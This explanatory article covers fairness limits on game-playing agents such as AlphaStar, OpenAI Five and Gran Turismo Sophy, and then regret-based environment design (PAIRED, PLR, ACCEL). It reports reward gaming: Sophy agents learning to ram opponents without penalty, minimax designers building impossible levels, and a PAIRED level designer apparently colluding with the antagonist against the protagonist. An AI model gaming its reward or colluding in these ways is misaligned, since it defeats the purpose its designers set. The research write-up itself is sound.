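A cap could account for accuracy by charging more time for harder clicks. Fitts's law, a standard result about human movement, puts the time to reach a target of width W at distance D at about

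a + b log₂(2D/W),

where a and b are constants measured from people. Under such a rule, picking one Stalker out of a crowd on the far side of the screen would take longer than repeating an order to the unit already selected. AlphaStar could still make the same decisions, but it couldn't carry them out faster than a skilled hand.

The Battle.net results don't show how much the tighter limits weakened AlphaStar, because DeepMind changed several other things at the same time. The new version played three races on four maps, saw the game through a camera and trained in a different league. DeepMind also didn't report a rematch with MaNa under the new rules. To isolate the effect of speed, it could have trained agents that differed only in their action limits and had each play a long series against the same professionals, giving them time to study how the agents played.

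## What fair-play rules were set for OpenAI Five and other game-playing agents?

DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions mainly to make its matches fairer. OpenAI also restricted OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, but mostly to make it easier to build and cheaper to train. Some of these restrictions slowed the program down, while others probably helped it win.

### What OpenAI Five could see and do

Two teams of five play Dota 2. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

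The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the program chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. A surprising event waited one to four frames for the next observation, and the network then had four more frames to respond. The average reaction time was therefore

(2.5 + 4) / 30 = 0.217 seconds,

with a range of 167 to 267 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see in controlled tests, and Berner and colleagues think that they are probably slower during a game of Dota.

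In June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* quoted a calculation by Greg Brockman of OpenAI that an earlier version had an average reaction time of 82.5 milliseconds. OpenAI raised this to about 200 milliseconds before a public match that August. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no change in how the program played, because its strength came more from teamwork than reflexes.

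Each copy of OpenAI Five's network received about 16,000 numbers at every step, such as the position and health of each visible unit, instead of a picture of the screen. It chose a type of action and, where needed, a target from a list of units or a point on a small grid, without moving a mouse. Parts of the map that its team couldn't see stayed hidden, as they do for human players.

### Limits for fairness and limits for convenience

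The table sorts the main limits by the reasons that Berner and colleagues give for them.

| Limit | Reason | Likely effect on a match |
|---|---|---|
| An action on every fourth frame only | Faster simulation, and reactions closer to a person's | Slows the program |
| Four more frames before each action | The game and the network can run at the same time | Slows the program |
| No information that is hidden from people | Fairness | Removes an advantage |
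| Numbers instead of a screen | To study planning rather than vision, and to avoid the cost of drawing every frame | Gives the program an advantage |
| 17 of the game's 117 heroes | OpenAI had not extended the program to the others | Narrows the game for both teams |
| No items that let a player control several units | To avoid extra engineering | Narrows the game for both teams |
| Hand-written scripts for buying items, choosing which to carry, improving abilities and moving the courier | Mostly left over from early in the project | Probably weakens the program |

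More than half of the reaction delay was a by-product of saving computing power, but it still made the matches fairer.

The small hero pool was also a convenience, but it gave OpenAI Five an advantage when the teams took turns picking heroes. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, few enough for the network to estimate its chance of winning with every one in advance. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶. The human players had learned to pick from the full pool. In the first game against the team OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

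Early OpenAI Five matches also simplified the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes in Dota. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier that nobody could kill, whereas in the normal game a team shared one that could die. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the constant supply of healing items let the program's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Indestructible couriers could also have served as scouts or shields, so OpenAI's match rules forbade using them this way. OpenAI later returned to the single courier because many viewers felt that they weren't watching real Dota.

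### The results

OpenAI Five won its first two games at the August 2018 match against strong players, including former professionals. For the third, OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes, and they deliberately chose a bad team. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost. Later that month, it lost two games to professional teams at The International, Dota's biggest tournament. OpenAI didn't think the switch to a single courier, six days before the event, had caused the defeats.

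On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Irpan (2019), a researcher, noted on his blog that one ranking placed OG only about 11th at the time. He didn't think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had also beaten other professional teams and would probably beat the best ones with more training.

Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public for a long weekend, in an event called the Arena. Clever strategies could exploit its earlier program for one-on-one Dota, and OpenAI wanted to find out how much they could also exploit OpenAI Five. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. But Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins, and people abandoned 3,140, some right after the heroes had been picked. Of the 4,117 finished games, the program won 4,075, or 99.0%.

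Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. One of them won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). That team was either far better than the others or had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. The overall win rate is a poor measure of such weaknesses, because most teams had only a few games to look for one.

### Was the contest with OpenAI Five fair?

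Berner and colleagues concede that the program received all its information at once at every step, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map and on individual units. They don't believe this introduced significant bias. The news site Motherboard, however, called the program's interface "basically cheating" and compared it to a team with programmable mice, which have led to disqualifications at human tournaments.

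The researcher Mike Cook, who viewed the project positively overall, pointed to moments in 2018 when OpenAI Five interrupted a spell or combined several heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite its 200-millisecond delay. This is probably partly because a person has to be looking at the right place, recognise the spell, choose a response and then move the mouse. The average human reaction time in a simple test includes little of this. OpenAI Five could respond to an event anywhere in view after the same short delay.

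Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, collect these criticisms and compare matches between people and programs since the 1990s. They start from the common view that a contest is unfair if something that shouldn't affect the game substantially favours one side. They then list seven respects in which a person and a program can differ:

- **Input:** what each side can perceive, and in what form.
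- **Output:** the available actions, and how quickly and precisely each side can carry them out.
- **Experience:** how much each has played this game and similar ones.
- **Knowledge:** access to information that others have compiled, such as chess openings.
- **Compute:** the processing power each side can use.
- **Psychology:** whether fear, joy or tiredness affects play.
- **Common sense:** what each knows about the world outside the game, for example that fire is dangerous.

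Input and output cause most of the disputes in video games but matter less in board games. A person placed AlphaGo's stones for it, and a robot arm wouldn't have made the match with Lee Sedol fairer. OpenAI Five's rules limited its output with a reaction delay and its input by hiding parts of the map, but they didn't limit how much it could practice. At the largest scale, each training batch contained about 4.5 days of play, and the system processed a batch every few seconds.

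Contests between people usually have rules about input and output, such as weight classes in sport or bans on some drugs, but differences in experience, knowledge or nerves count as part of skill. Canaan and colleagues observe that people may call these same differences unfair when a machine has the advantage.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history. This follows if all seven differences have to disappear, but a match can support a narrower claim without that. To show that a program plans better than people, its developers have to rule out speed and extra information as explanations, but they don't have to give it human traits such as nervousness. Canaan and colleagues also see value in unequal matches, since researchers often remove a program's advantages once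 it has reached a milestone.

### Teaching a racing program sportsmanship

*Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat four of the world's best players of a realistic driving game. The agent also had to drive in a way that other racers would accept. Peter Wurman of Sony AI told Scientific American that in most games, "the environment defines the rules and protects the users from each other". In racing, the cars can hit each other, and drivers rely on etiquette.

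Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tuned the penalties. Early agents lost points for any collision, including those caused by other drivers, and sometimes braked or gave way unnecessarily. When the researchers made the penalty very large, an agent pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round alone.

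The team therefore tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. In official races, stewards decide who was to blame for a collision and whether it was serious enough to punish. The software could detect that two cars had touched, but not who was at fault. Sony AI had too few labelled collisions to train a program to judge fault, so it wrote several sets of rules based on examples and on conversations with stewards. Under every version, the agents exploited the reward by finding ways to hit opponents without being penalised.

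Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents pushed other cars out of the way in a test against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The drivers warned that stewards would have thrown them out of the real event. In the remaining week, the team changed the reward to the sum of up to three penalties:

- a small one for any contact
- one for running into the back of another car, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
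- on one track, one for contact that the agent had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight

A simple model shows why the small penalty worked this time. Suppose that pushing a rival in a way that the other rules miss gains the agent G points, and that staying beside a rival is worth V points more than giving way but leads to contact with probability q. With a penalty of c for any contact, pushing doesn't pay if c is greater than G, and staying still pays if qc is less than V. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

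G < c < V/q.

If G is 3, V is 2 and q is 0.8, then V/q is 2.5, and no penalty can be both above 3 and below 2.5. If the agent learns to drive more safely near other cars and q falls to 0.2, V/q rises to 10, so any penalty between 3 and 10 works. Sony AI also attributes the change to the agents' better driving, along with a better choice of training opponents.

The choice of training opponents had a large effect on how the agents raced. The team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October 2021 version of Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and weren't competitive, as one would expect if such opponents raise q. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on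 both collisions and competitiveness.

In the July race, Sophy's cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. Sophy narrowly missed the top team score, then won a second event in October after further improvements.

A cap on how fast an agent can act is easier to enforce than a rule about fault, because software can count actions without judging them. Makers of racing games also struggle to assign fault. TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7's penalty system is still fundamentally broken* describes a player who was hit from behind and received a three-second penalty while the other driver went unpunished. This is one player's complaint, but Sony AI's agents learned to exploit the same kind of mistake.

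### Limits on recent agents

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the rewards of a later baseline version of Sophy, which still include a penalty for any collision and another that "tries to determine collision fault". The agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) can update its controls only 10 times a second in a game that runs at 60 frames per second, and each update can change the steering by at most 3 degrees, to keep it realistic. The agent also loses points for cutting corners and for bouncing off barriers to turn quickly.

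Elon Musk proposed stricter conditions in November 2025, when he challenged the South Korean team T1 to play League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2, against his company xAI's model Grok 5. According to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would watch a monitor through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a professional player. As of April 2026, nobody had confirmed a date for the match.

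T1's best-known player, Faker, also expects a limit on reaction speed. In a television interview reported by Taiwan's NOWnews (*LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*), he said a match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds. Lee Sedol, who appeared on the same show, warned that Faker would be in serious trouble without such limits.

Developers still choose their own limits, and the conditions announced for Grok are ambiguous. "No faster than a professional" could refer to a professional's average or fastest reaction, and to a simple response or one that requires a choice. Human eyes also see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a camera with 20/20 vision across the whole monitor would take in more at once than Faker can.

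## What goes wrong when one agent designs the levels another must solve?

In hide-and-seek, the agents set challenges for each other, but OpenAI's researchers chose the arena and the ranges from which the simulator drew its walls and boxes. In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm makes these choices and changes them as the learner improves. If this level designer is rewarded only when the learner fails, it tends to build unsolvable levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues gave it a better reward in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Even so, in one of their experiments the level designer seems to have helped one learner and hindered another.

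### A simulator with blanks to fill in

Dennis and colleagues start from an underspecified environment, a simulator with some settings left open. These free parameters could be the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze, or the friction of the floor and extra forces on the joints in a robot simulator. Setting every parameter produces a level, an ordinary environment in which an agent can train. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compare such a simulator to a level editor in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*.

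Formally, a level designer is a function Λ that maps the learner's current policy π to a probability distribution over settings θ. People still decide which parameters to leave open and what the level designer earns reward for.

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of warehouse bins. The objects can lie or stack in so many ways that a person could hardly list the ones that matter, but leaving their positions unspecified is easy.

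Leibo and colleagues' definition of an autocurriculum requires only that several adapting things interact, so one of them can be a level designer. When the learner masters a level, the designer gets less reward from it and moves to another, much as the seekers in hide-and-seek changed their strategy when the hiders locked the ramps. Hiders can use only the moves the game gives them, which usually leave the seekers some reply, but a level designer chooses the terrain and can choose levels with no solution.

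The simplest kind of unsupervised environment design is domain randomisation, which OpenAI used for its hide-and-seek layouts. It draws every environment parameter at random, regardless of the learner. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as a level designer whose reward is the same for every level.

Random levels rarely have much structure. If 50 blocks are placed at random on different tiles of a 13 by 13 grid, the chance that they fill a given row except for one gap is about 1 in 600,000. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a Google Research post, shows an agent trained on random levels that couldn't find the goal in a simple four-room level because it had not learned to walk around walls.

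### Why a minimax adversary builds impossible levels

A minimax adversary is a level designer that earns reward only for making the learner score badly. If U^θ(π) is the score of policy π on level θ, it chooses

Λ(π) = argmin over θ of U^θ(π).

*COvolve* (2026), a paper on levels and policies generated by language models, still uses this as its simple example of a level designer. Suppose the designer has three levels to choose from.

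| Level | Best possible score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary picks the impossible level, since 0 is the lowest score in the third column. The learner then scores 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Its score stays at 0, the best result the adversary can get, so the adversary has no reason to change the level and the arms race ends after one move.

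This is specification gaming with the fault in the reward. The researchers wanted useful practice and paid for low scores.

Researchers could try to discard impossible levels. This is easy in a maze, because software can search for a path from the start to the goal. For a robot under changing forces, finding out whether any policy could keep it upright may be as hard as training one. A filter also wouldn't stop the adversary from choosing the hardest level that remains, from which a beginner may learn little.

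Regret is the best score achievable on a level minus the learner's score:

Regret(θ, π) = max over π* of U^θ(π*) − U^θ(π).

In the table, a level designer that maximises regret picks the hard level, where the learner could score 0.8 more. The impossible level has a regret of 0 because even a perfect player would score nothing there.

### Choosing a policy by its worst regret

Regret can also be used to compare policies, and Dennis and colleagues connect it to older decision theory on choices whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's rule, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. The minimax adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

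Two examples in the paper show how the first two rules can go wrong. In the first, there are two levels. Policy A scores 0 on both, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret picks B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

The second example has five levels. One policy scores 75 on every level, and five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. If 75 counts as success, only the first policy succeeds on every level. But it averages 75 and the others average 80, so choosing by average score on random levels selects a policy that fails on one level. The largest regret is 25 for the first policy and 100 for each of the others, so minimax regret selects the first.

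Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, under two conditions. At least one policy must be able to succeed on all of those levels, and the gap between success scores and failure scores must be wider than the spread within either group.

### The three agents in PAIRED

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible policy for each level, and researchers who had that policy would not need to train one. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) instead estimates regret with a second learner. The protagonist is the agent researchers want to train, and the antagonist plays the same levels as a stand-in for the best possible player. A third agent, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, designs the levels.

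In each round, the level designer sets the parameters, and then the two players try the level separately, several times each. With policies π^P for the protagonist and π^A for the antagonist, the regret is

U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P).

Training pushes the level designer and the antagonist to increase the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, and pushes the protagonist to reduce it. An impossible level earns the designer nothing, because both players score 0.

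In practice, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. They found that this reduced noise and rewarded solvable levels more accurately. Suppose both players solve a level half of the time and earn 1 for each success. A perfect player would always earn 1, so the true regret is 0.5, but the difference between the players' averages is 0. With four attempts each, the antagonist's best score is 1 unless it fails every time, so the estimate is on average

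1 − 0.5⁴ − 0.5 ≈ 0.44.

The drawback is that luck can raise the estimate even when skill makes no difference. If success on a level depended on a coin toss that no player could influence, the true regret would be 0, but the estimate would still be 0.44.

Regret alone doesn't rule out levels that are solvable but far too hard. If a perfect player would score 1 and the learner scores 0, the regret is 1, more than for the hard level in the table. A bonus for speed helps here. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal at step M of a possible T earned

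1 − 0.9 × M/T.

With T = 250, an antagonist that finishes a level in 10 steps gets a reward of 0.964, and one that needs 100 steps gets 0.64. If the protagonist fails both levels, the level designer gets more reward from the shorter one. Once the protagonist can solve the shorter level quickly, the regret on that level falls almost to 0, and the designer gets more reward from the longer one. The levels therefore start easy and get harder without a preset schedule, as long as the antagonist can solve them and the protagonist keeps learning.

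### What the equilibrium result promises

PAIRED's main theoretical result concerns a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three agents gains by changing alone. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the level designer and the antagonist couldn't gain by changing together. Under both assumptions, the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy:

π^P minimises, over all policies π, the largest value of U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π) that any θ and π^A can produce.

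The proof treats the level designer and the antagonist as a single player. The game then has two sides with exactly opposite rewards, so the result follows from a standard theorem about such games.

The second assumption rules out equilibria in which nobody learns. Suppose the level is impossible and both players fail on every level. The antagonist can't gain by improving, because it can't solve this level however well it plays. The level designer can't gain by offering another level, because the antagonist would fail there too. The protagonist has nothing to gain either. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the regret would increase only if the designer offered a solvable level and the antagonist also learned to solve it.

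Without the second assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to 0, so the regret can't be positive at equilibrium. It can't be positive on any other level either, because the level designer would switch to that one. This guarantee is only as good as the antagonist, so it has no value in the example with two useless players. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) concludes that the level designer can't continue to train the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving.

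Something like the useless equilibrium may have appeared in Dennis and colleagues' experiments. In one version, the level designer chose what to put on each tile of the maze in turn. The mazes that agents learned to solve had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the version the researchers adopted. The researchers suspect that the tile-by-tile designer, acting randomly at first, built mostly impossible mazes, so the players learned nothing and the regret gave the designer no signal to improve on.

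The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge.

### The maze results

The mazes were grids with 13 by 13 free tiles. The level designer placed the agent and the goal, then had 50 turns to place blocks. A player could see only a 5 by 5 area. For the minimax comparison, Dennis and colleagues used the same kind of level designer without an antagonist. For domain randomisation, they placed everything at random.

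They then tested the players on levels none of them had trained on. In two tests that changed only the number of blocks, all three methods did well, although minimax did worse than the others with 50 blocks. The gap was largest on levels people had designed to be difficult. The table gives the success rates on two of these levels.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
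| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers ten attempts by agents from each of five training runs, so 18% means nine successes in 50. Five runs are not many, and even PAIRED's agents failed most of the time. But PAIRED was the only method whose solvable paths kept getting longer during training. Minimax agents ended up solving mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained on random levels, and using a population of minimax adversaries and agents didn't help.

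Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a fixed antagonist, where the player that did best on a level took that role. These versions did better than minimax and domain randomisation on the difficult test levels but worse than the original version. The researchers take this as a sign that cooperation between the level designer and a fixed antagonist matters in practice.

### A protagonist that fell behind

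PAIRED can get stuck even when all of its levels are solvable. Mediratta and colleagues used it to train agents in a car-racing game where the level designer sets 12 points that define each track. At first, the designer exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so badly that the protagonist never recovered. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler, and the antagonist continued to do well on them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, though the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm.

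The level designer kept proposing the same kind of level because it earns the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist fails, and that level stays the same if the protagonist stops learning. Like a minimax adversary that proposes unsolvable levels, the designer wasted the protagonist's training time, even though the other player could solve its levels.

Mediratta and colleagues also point out that the level designer is itself hard to train. In the maze, it gets no reward until it has set a whole level, and both players change while it learns. It often settles on a narrow range of designs. Many later methods therefore select or alter randomly generated levels, but Mead, Lacerda and colleagues still report that regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026).

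### The hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested continuous movement with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in MuJoCo. Each level consists of extra turning forces on the robot's joints at every time step. The robots first trained for 100 iterations without interference. The level designer's strength then rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 iterations.

At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's level designer kept the task solvable because it earned nothing from forces that toppled both robots. Agents trained with PAIRED also coped better with changes to the robot's mass and friction. The experiment did not compare PAIRED with domain randomisation, and a carefully chosen limit on the minimax adversary's strength might have narrowed the gap.

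### The level designer and the antagonist collude

The PAIRED team also had a failure with a simulated robot, which Dharna and colleagues describe in their collection of anecdotes. The level designer could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an episode. Training failed, and the level designer appeared to tell the two players apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

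The regret formula has the same θ on both sides, because both players are supposed to face the same level. If the level designer can give the antagonist level θ_A and the protagonist level θ_P, its reward becomes

U^(θ_A)(π^A) − U^(θ_P)(π^P).

The designer can now give the antagonist the easy level from the earlier table and the protagonist the impossible one. Its reward is 1 − 0 = 1, more than the 0.8 it could get from the hard level. The protagonist again gets an impossible level, as it did with the minimax adversary.

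The researchers never established how the level designer told the two players apart. They suspect that once the players began to visit different states, such as different postures or speeds, the designer could identify the player from its current state. The antagonist may even have learned to return to states that the designer could recognise.

This could happen without any messages between the level designer and the antagonist. Suppose that, by chance, the antagonist tends to lean forward and the protagonist tends to lean back. If the designer stiffens the joints of any robot that leans back, the gap between the two robots' scores widens, so training reinforces the stiffening. The antagonist then scores better by leaning further forward. Training strengthens any habit that widens the gap, because the designer and the antagonist both earn reward from it.

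If this explanation is right, the protagonist could also have escaped by leaning forward, because the level designer would have mistaken it for the antagonist. But the players couldn't observe each other, so it would have had to find the right posture by accident. It would also have learned to pass for the antagonist instead of learning to move better.

To the level designer, the two players are part of the environment, and the loophole is in its interface, which let it observe the state of the robot it was pushing and react during the episode. The hopper in the 2020 paper doesn't allow this, because its level designer observes only the time step and both players receive the same forces. The mazes don't allow it either, because the level designer finishes building before anyone moves. Dharna and colleagues don't say whether the hopper's rules were a response to the collusion. One drawback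 of the rules is that a level designer that can't see the robot can't choose to push it when it is off balance.

The researchers who ran the experiment published this account six years later, without figures or the number of runs. It is good evidence that the level designer treated the players differently, but much weaker evidence about why. Training a separate program to guess from the robot's state which player is in control would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the program should guess well, and the forces should depend on the same features of the state that the program uses.

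### Designing levels for hide-and-seek

Regret is harder to apply when the learners compete with each other. In hide-and-seek, the best score a team can achieve on a level depends on how well its opponents play. Kanitscheider and Edwards therefore tried other rewards for an agent that chose the levels, based on how well the learners predict their own results.

One reward for level designers was value prediction error, which measures how far the learners' value function is from the reward they receive. It worked well in hide-and-seek, but random events could keep the error high. If a level ends in +1 or −1 by pure chance, the best prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. A designer rewarded for prediction error could choose such levels forever, even though they teach the learners nothing, much as the Pokémon agent stayed to watch the flowers. According to a summary by He (2022), many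 earlier rewards for level designers had the same kind of weakness, since they could be high when the learners were making no real progress.

The most consistent reward was value disagreement, which measures how much the predictions of several separately trained value functions differ. On the level that ends by chance, the value functions would all eventually predict 0, and the reward would disappear. Advanced skills emerged faster and more reliably with this reward, both in hide-and-seek and in a single-agent maze.

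## How well do later regret-based methods prevent degenerate levels?

Many of the methods that followed PAIRED replace the trained level designer with a random generator, and use a score to choose which levels the learner practises on. This leaves no designer that could collude with a player or stall in training, so the quality of the levels depends mostly on the score. The usual scores exclude most impossible levels, but they can still favour levels that the learner has already mastered or can solve only by guessing.

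### Replaying the most useful levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method usually called PLR. It needs only a generator that can rebuild a level from an identifier, such as the random seed that produced it. Each training episode has four steps:

1. Choose at random between a new level and an old one.
2. For a new level, run the generator. For an old one, pick from the levels seen so far, favouring high scores and levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time.
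3. Play the level and train on the result.
4. Update the level's score.

The score is the average value prediction error during the episode, much like one of the rewards that Kanitscheider and Edwards tried for their level designer. If a level is far too hard, the agent always fails, the value function learns to predict failure, and the error is small. The error is also small on levels that the agent always solves, and large on levels that it solves only some of the time. Impossible levels therefore get low scores without anyone checking whether they are solvable.

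The probability of replaying level i is

(1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i).

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. In the main experiments β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level had 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. P_stale grows with the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. It matters because a score is based on the agent's last attempt at the level, and a level that was too hard then may now be useful practice.

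PLR was tested on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Agents trained with PLR scored 28% more on average than agents that trained on the same levels in uniformly random order, with clear gains in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a method that alters the game's images during training, PLR scored 76% more.

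### Training on less data

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, connected PLR to the theory behind PAIRED. They model it as a game between a learner and two teachers, one that generates levels and one that chooses old levels to replay. Suppose that scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and that a share p of training uses levels chosen for their regret while the rest uses random levels. At equilibrium, the learner's worst regret is then at most

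2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

above the lowest possible value. If scores run from 0 to 1 and half of the training uses random levels, the gap can be as large as 1, so the result guarantees nothing. If p is 1, the gap disappears.

This led to robust PLR, which plays random levels only to score them and trains only on replayed ones. Training on random levels favors a policy that does fairly well on typical levels, even if it performs somewhat worse where regret is highest. In an example that Jiang and colleagues constructed, using random levels for half of training raises the worst-case regret from 0.5 to almost 0.75.

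Robust PLR also needs a score closer to regret, and Jiang and colleagues used two:

- **Positive value loss** averages the value function's errors over an episode but counts only those where the agent did better than predicted.
- **MaxMC** (maximum Monte Carlo) takes the best score the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction, averaged over the episode.

Both replace the unknown best policy with something the learner has already achieved.

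In eight test mazes, robust PLR's agents averaged 0.6 out of 1 after 250 million steps, compared with 0.5 for ordinary PLR, 0.4 for random levels, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0 for a minimax adversary. The gaps were larger in a car-racing game, where agents trained on generated tracks and were tested on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR averaged 534 points, compared with 408 for PLR, 341 for random tracks and 19 for PAIRED, even though it made half as many training updates as PLR. Adding replay to PAIRED raised its score to 293, still below random tracks.

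Part of PAIRED's lead over random levels in the 2020 study probably came from denser mazes. According to Jiang and colleagues, the random generator in that study placed 25 blocks, while PAIRED's designer could place up to 50. When both had 50 in the later maze experiments, PAIRED did worse than random levels.

As with PAIRED, the guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. One obstacle is that the mix of levels keeps shifting as the learner changes (*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, 2026).

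### Editing levels instead of drawing new ones

Random generation becomes less useful as levels get larger, because a suitable level becomes rarer. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, dealt with this by making small changes to levels that already have high scores. Their method, ACCEL, starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and then repeats a cycle:

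1. Choose at random between generating a level and replaying one.
2. If generating, play the new level without training on it and store it if its score is high enough.
3. If replaying, play a stored level and train on it.
4. Make a few edits to the replayed level, such as adding or removing blocks.
5. Play the edited version without training and store it if its score is high enough.

ACCEL evolves levels through small edits and estimates their regret by positive value loss. It assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, but one extra block can seal off a maze's goal. When the agent tries a sealed maze, the estimated regret should be near zero, so the maze should not be stored. An earlier method, POET, also evolved levels, but it used a minimax objective and relied on a handwritten rule to reject bad levels. In a walking task, the rule kept only levels on which the agent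 scored between 50 and 300, and a rule like this has to be rewritten for each game.

ACCEL's agents solved 53% of mazes with 51 by 51 tiles, which were much larger than those they trained on. PLR's agents solved 25%, and the other methods failed. In a task where a two-legged robot walks over rough terrain, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result. Agents trained by the other methods may have learned only to avoid falling, which loses 100 points, instead of trying to walk. On the hardest terrain, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground, ACCEL's agents still succeeded in only 12% of attempts and PLR's in 1%.

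Starting with simple levels helped more in the walking task than in the mazes, but it isn't always possible. Parker-Holder and colleagues mention that in hide-and-seek, levels that are easy for the agents may be more complicated to design. An empty arena, for example, gives hiders nothing to hide behind.

### What the scores measure

The scores can be compared with true regret in a simple case. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the learner succeeds in a share p of attempts, and the value function correctly predicts p at the start of an episode. Ignoring discounting, MaxMC at the start is 1 − p if the learner has ever succeeded on the level. Positive value loss is 1 − p after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages p(1 − p).

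| Level | True regret | MaxMC | Positive value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, solved in 20% of attempts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Solvable, never solved so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal behind one of two identical doors, learner guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both estimates correctly give impossible levels a score of 0, but they also give 0 to solvable levels that the learner has never solved, where true regret is highest. This may do little harm at first, because a learner gains little from failing every time. But it could help explain why Mead and colleagues found that existing estimates miss challenging levels.

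Real value functions also make mistakes. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the estimates in a simulated navigation task where a robot must reach a goal using distance readings. For an agent trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate. MaxMC was slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, the opposite of what a regret estimate should do. Positive value loss was a little better at finding levels the agent solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to mastered levels.

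Agents trained this way therefore spend much of their practice on levels they can already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't easily predict whether it will succeed. They conclude that the estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret, but that is a strong claim for a slight correlation measured with one agent, and it doesn't show that the estimates fail equally badly everywhere.

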